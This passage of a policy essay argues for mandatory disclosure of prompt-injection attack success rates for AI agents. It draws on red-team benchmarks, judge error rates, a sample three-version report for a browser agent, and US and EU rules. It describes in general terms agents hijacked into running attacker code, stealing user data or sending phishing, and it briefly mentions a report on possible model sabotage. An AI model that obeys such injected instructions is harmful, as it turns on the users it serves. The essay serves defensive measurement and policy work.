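Outsiders can test only what developers let them reach. For the competition, Gray Swan asked companies that filter their API traffic by default to turn the filters off, so the results apply to the models rather than to the products built on them. Fredrikson told Kahn that every model on the public platform now has guardrails. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the October contest also targets the finished programs around the models. Its results should therefore be closer to what customers experience.

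Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its misuse classifiers on. It has a good security reason, since the classifiers keep testers from misusing a powerful model. But because of this rule, an older model answered 23% of the benchmark requests sent to Fable 5.1, so outsiders can't fully test the new model by itself. Gray Swan tested other developers' models as the public gets them, and Anthropic acknowledges that these may include extra protections.

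A benchmark may also test models under different settings. Gray Swan turned thinking off for most models in the competition but left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In the organizers' one direct comparison, replayed attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 30% of the time with thinking on and 35% with it off. If thinking also helps other models resist attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro came last even though it had an advantage over most of the models.

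Testers can't make access equal by themselves, but they can publish the settings for each model. Developers could give a government institute or vetted testers access under contract for tests without safeguards, as they already do in private contests. The contract would be more useful to the public if it guaranteed the tester's right to publish the attack success rate.

### Changing products and testing mistakes

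A benchmark score describes a model only as it was when tested. When Timm and colleagues compared two versions of Grok, the number of expert-designed jailbreaks that worked throughout biology fell from ten to none, while the newer version did about as badly or worse in the other four fields. A buyer of the newer version who relied on the older score would have overestimated the risk in biology and perhaps underestimated it in the other fields.

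Frequent retesting helps keep benchmark results current. The Hazard Tracker dates its reports, and FAR.AI promises to update its leaderboard with each major release. Replaying a fixed set of attacks is much quicker than running a new contest. But a developer can change a hosted product's safeguards without changing the model's name, so outsiders may not know that it needs retesting.

Testers also make mistakes. Gray Swan, for example, has corrected its mislabelled "without thinking" runs on Claude models. The error shows that an outside tester depends on settings the developer controls. The tracker now has a changelog, where readers can see when a score changes, and a page for reporting errors.

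The judge can be wrong as well. FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 responses by hand to check the automated judge behind their leaderboard. It missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. If the true success rate is *p*, such a judge will on average report

$$0.764\,p+0.023\,(1-p)$$

The judge overstates attack success rates below about 9% and understates higher ones. A true rate of zero would appear as 2.3%, and a true rate of 50% as about 39%. These errors matter little for FAR.AI's ranking, because a jailbreak has to work on 75% of requests to count, and the judge missed about the same share for both of the models where misses were common. In a hijacking test, where the best models score around 1%, most of the successes the same judge recorded for those models would be false alarms. A program that checks the agent's actions avoids much of this problem, since it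 can match a forbidden tool call exactly.

Readers can make such corrections only when testers publish their methods and error rates, as FAR.AI did. Private test items are harder to check. The public has to trust that Gray Swan's attacks are fair and its grading is accurate, unless one of the government institutes reruns the benchmark and reports the results.

### What only developers can supply

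Independent benchmarks are better than developers' own figures for comparing companies because they test every model against the same attacks. They also cover companies that publish little. FrontierBreach reports attack success rates for models from 11 developers. In its spring comparison, VentureBeat found usable prompt injection figures from only three developers, and one developer's figures were for guardrails rather than an agent.

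Independent benchmarks can also show how much a developer's figure depends on its choice of attacker. PromptArmor's 7.6% attack success rate for GPT-6 Astra and Gray Swan's 8.5% are both far above the 0.21% that OpenAI measured with GPT-Red. The tests differ too much for the outside results to show that OpenAI's figure is wrong, but a buyer who saw only the 0.21% would have too favorable an impression.

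But most of these tests cover models rather than the products customers use. To test a business platform, an outsider would need an account, realistic data and permission to attack it. AIRQ covers 100 products, the most of any outside review, but its reviewers rely on what companies publish. Under Adversa AI's rules, a company that advertises input filtering without open code or a published rate of resistance to injections can get at most one point out of three for that feature.

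An outsider who attacks a finished product can measure how often it fails, but usually can't tell whether the model resisted an attack or a classifier blocked it. The developer can test the product with each safeguard on and off, repeat the test when a safeguard changes, and do both before the product goes on sale. A company that builds its own agent through the API loses those safeguards, and without the developer's results it can't tell how much the product's good score depended on them.

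Outside tests can't replace developers' figures, but they give good reason not to rely on those figures alone. A developer's report is most credible when it includes at least one test that someone else designed, ran and was free to publish regardless of the result.

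## How a reporting requirement could be written

Under the compromise described earlier, a developer would publish its results and keep its attacks confidential. A reporting requirement would still need to specify which company reports, when, to whom and how much.

### Who reports

In March 2026, Anthropic answered a US government request for information on agent security. It divided an agent into four layers: the model, the tools, the harness (the program that runs the model step by step) and the environment that limits what the agent can reach. Different companies often control different layers, as in HubSpot's Breeze.

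Anthropic thinks that standard tests suit the model and the classifiers that detect attacks, but that product-level protections are harder to standardize from outside. A reporting requirement based on this view would apply to a few model developers, which already have staff to run the tests. But Anthropic also argues that the harness and the environment determine how much damage a successful injection does, so an attack success rate for the model alone would leave out much of what a customer needs to know.

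The duty to report could instead fall on whoever sells the agent. The seller could report one rate per surface for the product with its default settings. The model developer would have to give the seller the developer's own results, with and without safeguards. Companies that sell agents built on their own models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would have both responsibilities.

A business that only deploys an agent is a poor candidate for public reporting, because it would have to describe its internal systems to people who can't buy the agent. It still needs to test its own setup, especially if it turns off a default protection. If it is a bank or a hospital, its regulator could ask for the results.

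### What triggers a report

Agents often reach customers in stages, so requiring a report at launch could leave the deadline unclear. Anthropic first released its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, to about a thousand subscribers. It later opened the agent to all paying users but still called it a research preview in March 2026. A reporting duty that began at "general release" might not have applied even then. A safer rule would tie the duty to the number of people who can use the agent, whatever the company calls the release.

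Updates are harder to define, because a developer can change a hosted agent every day. Some changes clearly matter, such as a new model, a new surface or the removal of a default safeguard. A rule could also require a new report whenever the success rate rises by half, but random variation would often trigger that requirement. With safeguards on, six or seven of 1,290 browser attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8. If the expected number is 6.5 and attempts are independent, about one test in eight of an unchanged product will have ten or more successes, which is a rise of more than half.

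Fixed intervals avoid that problem. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks, commits the company to a risk report every three to six months and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. Capability is the wrong trigger for reports on prompt injection, since a less capable model can be easier to hijack. Six months is also too long between reports, because Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks after the card for Fable 5.1.

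A workable rule might require developers to report at launch and with each new model, and to retest every three months with new attacks. Retesting would catch cases where attackers have improved but the agent hasn't changed.

### What a company may withhold, and for how long

Anthropic already publishes redacted reports on catastrophic risk. In its report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it removed text that it expected to directly increase the risk of misuse. It also removed commercially sensitive text where the public benefit didn't justify revealing it. Under its current policy, Anthropic can redact text for reasons of legal obligation, intellectual property, public safety or privacy. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly.

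Public safety is a good reason to withhold the text of an attack, but a much weaker reason to withhold its success rate. Commercial sensitivity is easier to abuse as a reason, because a developer with a bad rate could truthfully call it commercially sensitive. A reporting rule would have to state that developers can't redact the rate, the counts behind it or the test settings.

Outside reviewers can check whether a company redacts too much. Under Anthropic's policy, they receive a nearly complete report and publish their opinion of it, including whether the redactions are reasonable. The policy guarantees this review only when a report covers highly capable models and is so heavily redacted that readers can't properly judge its conclusions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluator METR says it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public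 version of a report. METR tries to mark where its conclusions rest on evidence the public can't see.

A company can also redact more than it needs to. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report left out one incident. Anthropic had used a Claude model to review the draft. Anthropic published the model's criticism that the report could have included a more abstract account of the incident, and called the criticism fair. In a security report, a developer could likewise describe an attack as "an injection in a calendar invitation" and leave out the invitation's text.

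The regulator's copy of the attacks needs protection too. Attacks that beat resistant models often work on weaker ones, as NIST notes, so a leak of one developer's attacks could endanger other companies' customers. The regulator could reduce this risk by inspecting the attacks at the developer's offices and keeping only the results.

The rule could require developers to give the results to the regulator and customers under contract immediately, and to publish the attack success rate at launch and a description of the weak spots after a fix. If the developer names a specific upcoming improvement, the rule could also allow a short delay in publishing the rate. The 90 days customary for software flaws would be too long, because the public would have received the rate for Fable 5.1 about 20 days after its successor came out. A 30-day delay would have left about 40 days in which the published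 rate described the latest model.

### One report in three versions

The table is a sample report on Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser, based on the test that Anthropic published on May 28, 2026, and that VentureBeat described. The customer is a company that builds its own browser agent through the API. "Attached" means confidential material that the regulator would receive.

| Entry | Public version | Customer version | Regulator version |
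|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork, running Opus 4.8 | The customer's own agent, running Opus 4.8 through the API | Both, with exact model and safeguard versions attached |
| Browser safeguards | On | Not included in the API | Results with each safeguard on and off attached |
| Successful attempts | With safeguards, 0.5% (six or seven of 1,290); without, 31.5% (about 406) | 31.5% (about 406 of 1,290) | Both, with a log of every attempt attached |
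| Environments breached at least once | With safeguards, at most 7 of 129; without, 81 | 81 of 129, or 63% (95% interval about 54% to 71%) | Both, with a list attached |
| Settings | Thinking on; with thinking off and safeguards on, no attack succeeded | Thinking on | Results for all settings attached |
| Attackers | Professionals with ten tries per environment, who first developed their attacks against Opus 4.7 | Same | Same, with their instructions attached |
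| Training | Anthropic kept the test environments out of training | Same | Same, with supporting records attached |
| Previous model | Opus 4.7, 40.0% without safeguards | Same | Same, with the full results attached |
| Weak spots | Not listed | Kinds of task that broke, under a confidentiality agreement | Successful attacks and transcripts attached |
| Withheld, and why | Breached tasks and attack texts, for public safety | Attack texts, for public safety | Nothing, unless the law forbids sharing it |
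| Advice to the reader | These rates apply only to browsing. Check payments and messages before the agent sends them. | Do not quote the 0.5% rate. Test your own agent before using it. | None |

The customer version leaves out the 0.5% rate, which doesn't apply to agents built through the API and would understate the measured rate by a factor of 63.

The public version gives both rates, so readers can see how much the product depends on its safeguards. The public can't check whether Anthropic left out any attempts, but the regulator could compare the public figures with the full log and announce whether they match, without revealing any of the attacks.

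The regulator's version could also cover what happened during failed attacks. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents, recommends measuring the process as well as the outcome, for example how often an agent violates a constraint and how complete the record of its actions is. If an injection makes an agent open a forbidden file but the agent then stops, most tests count the attack as a failure, but the regulator would still want to know that the agent opened the file.

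### Routes to adoption in December 2026

Purchasing conditions are the fastest route, because a buyer can demand figures without waiting for a law. A contract could require the developer to provide the customer version of the report and prompt notice when a safeguard changes, and could let the buyer leave if the attack success rate on a new test exceeds an agreed limit. Anthropic says large companies and regulated industries already need security guarantees before they let agents do sensitive work. However, VentureBeat's proposed clauses are only advice, and private contracts tend to keep the results private. A government buyer could make publication a condition of sale, which would help small customers too.

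An industry standard for measuring prompt injection would give buyers something definite to ask for, but VentureBeat found none at the end of May 2026. Anthropic would like industry-led bodies to write the standards, and cites how quickly companies adopted its Model Context Protocol. The comparison is a little optimistic. Companies had a commercial reason to adopt the protocol, because it lets their products work together, whereas a common security test may show that a company's product is worse than its competitors'.

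The main American initiative is the request that Anthropic answered, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). CAISI, which is part of NIST, published it on January 8, 2026. CAISI asked what model developers should tell the companies that build agents on their models, which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities if they became mandatory or public, and how companies could keep shared information secure. These questions are closely related to the dispute over success rates, but CAISI did not include them among those it asked respondents to prioritize if they had little time.

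Comments closed on March 9. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the most common recommendation was to extend NIST's existing security frameworks to agents rather than build a new regime. Amazon and Microsoft were among those who recommended this. An attack success rate could be one more item that companies test and record under such a framework.

In May, CAISI's staff published their summary of the comments, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). They report wide agreement that security concerns are holding back the use of agents. Commenters wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help companies share information and promote standards. NIST has said the comments will inform voluntary guidelines, so the process isn't designed to produce a legal duty.

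The EU's general-purpose AI code comes closer to mandatory test reporting. Signatories that develop the most powerful models must give the AI Office a report on each model, including its evaluation results. They must publish a summary only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive information. The code focuses on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. A developer could include a prompt injection test as evidence about its safeguards, but the code doesn't require developers to report an attack success rate for agents.

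Another duty is scheduled to start in December 2027, when the AI Act's postponed rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply. Article 13 requires the provider of such a system to tell the businesses that use it what level of robustness and cybersecurity the provider has tested and the businesses can expect. An attack success rate would be a natural way to do this for an agent that screens job applicants. But the article doesn't specify a measure or require the provider to inform the public, and it wouldn't cover an ordinary email agent, which isn't high-risk.

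California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but its definition of catastrophic risk is too narrow to cover most agent hijackings. The incident laws described earlier apply only after something has gone wrong. None of these American or European rules requires a developer to publish how often prompt injections succeed against its agents. Individual agencies' purchasing rules and unfinished technical standards could still require such figures.

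### Costs to small developers

Anthropic says every realistic test of a deployed agent now requires custom engineering, which is hardest on small companies. If one test costs $100,000, a company with 1,000 customers who each pay $1,200 a year would spend about 8% of its revenue on a single test, or a third on quarterly tests. A company with 100,000 such customers would spend about 0.3% of its revenue on quarterly tests.

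Supporters can reply that much of the work only has to be done once. Anthropic wants more investment in reusable test environments, and CAISI has released its additions to the AgentDojo benchmark for anyone to use. A small company could run a shared test on its default product and cite the model developer's results for the rest.

It would make more sense to base exemptions on what an agent can access than on the size of its developer. Exempting small companies would be simpler, but a company with ten employees can sell an agent that reads email and makes payments. The requirement could exempt a coding agent confined to an empty folder but cover any agent with access to bank accounts.

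### Liability for published figures

A published rate can be used as evidence in court. A customer whose agent is compromised by an attack could argue that a rate of 0.5% was misleading, or that a rate of 20% proves the developer knew the product was unsafe. Lawyers might therefore advise a company not to publish a rate, or to test less so that it has nothing to publish.

A law could include a safe harbor, a rule that protects companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. A developer that followed the standard method and reported the result accurately wouldn't be liable merely because its customers' experience differed from the test. The EU code takes a similar approach to incident reports, which its signatories agree are not admissions of wrongdoing.

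The safe harbor should apply only if the developer discloses all the qualifying tests it ran in the period. A developer that ran five and published only the best one would mislead readers even if every number in its report were accurate. The safe harbor also shouldn't excuse a company that found a serious weakness and did nothing about it. Keeping results secret doesn't fully protect a company, because a court may order it to hand over its internal tests.

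### A weak metric fixed in law

The history of AgentDojo shows the risk of naming a particular test in a law. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how CAISI's staff spent several days improving the benchmark, including fixing bugs in its standard scenarios. They also added three dangers it had not covered: running an attacker's program, stealing large amounts of a user's data and sending personalized phishing emails. The agent they tested often followed the malicious instructions in all three. If a law had required the original version, developers could have complied without testing for any of these dangers.

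The Frontier Model Forum calls the field of agent security "still nascent" and says agents remain hard to evaluate. Anthropic shares the trade group TechNet's worry that mandates could lock in particular approaches too early, but Anthropic also wants governments to include measurement expectations in regulation "where appropriate". Regulation can include these expectations without locking in an approach if the law requires developers to measure and report attack success rates and lets a technical body choose and update the test.

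What the test counts matters as well. Several companies, including Perplexity and CrowdStrike, told CAISI that an agent needs at least one layer of enforcement outside the model, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). The address check in CaMeL, described earlier, is one such layer. A legal metric would give a company credit for building such a layer if it counted completed harmful actions in the finished product, but not if it counted how often the model was fooled.

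Lawmakers could go further and set a maximum attack success rate, but a bad test would do less harm under a disclosure rule. If the test is too easy, the reported rates would be uninformative, and outsiders could challenge them with results from a harder test. A maximum based on the same easy test would give weak products official approval. Lawmakers could also make the required metric expire after two years unless the technical body renews it, so that an outdated test would lapse even if nobody repealed it.
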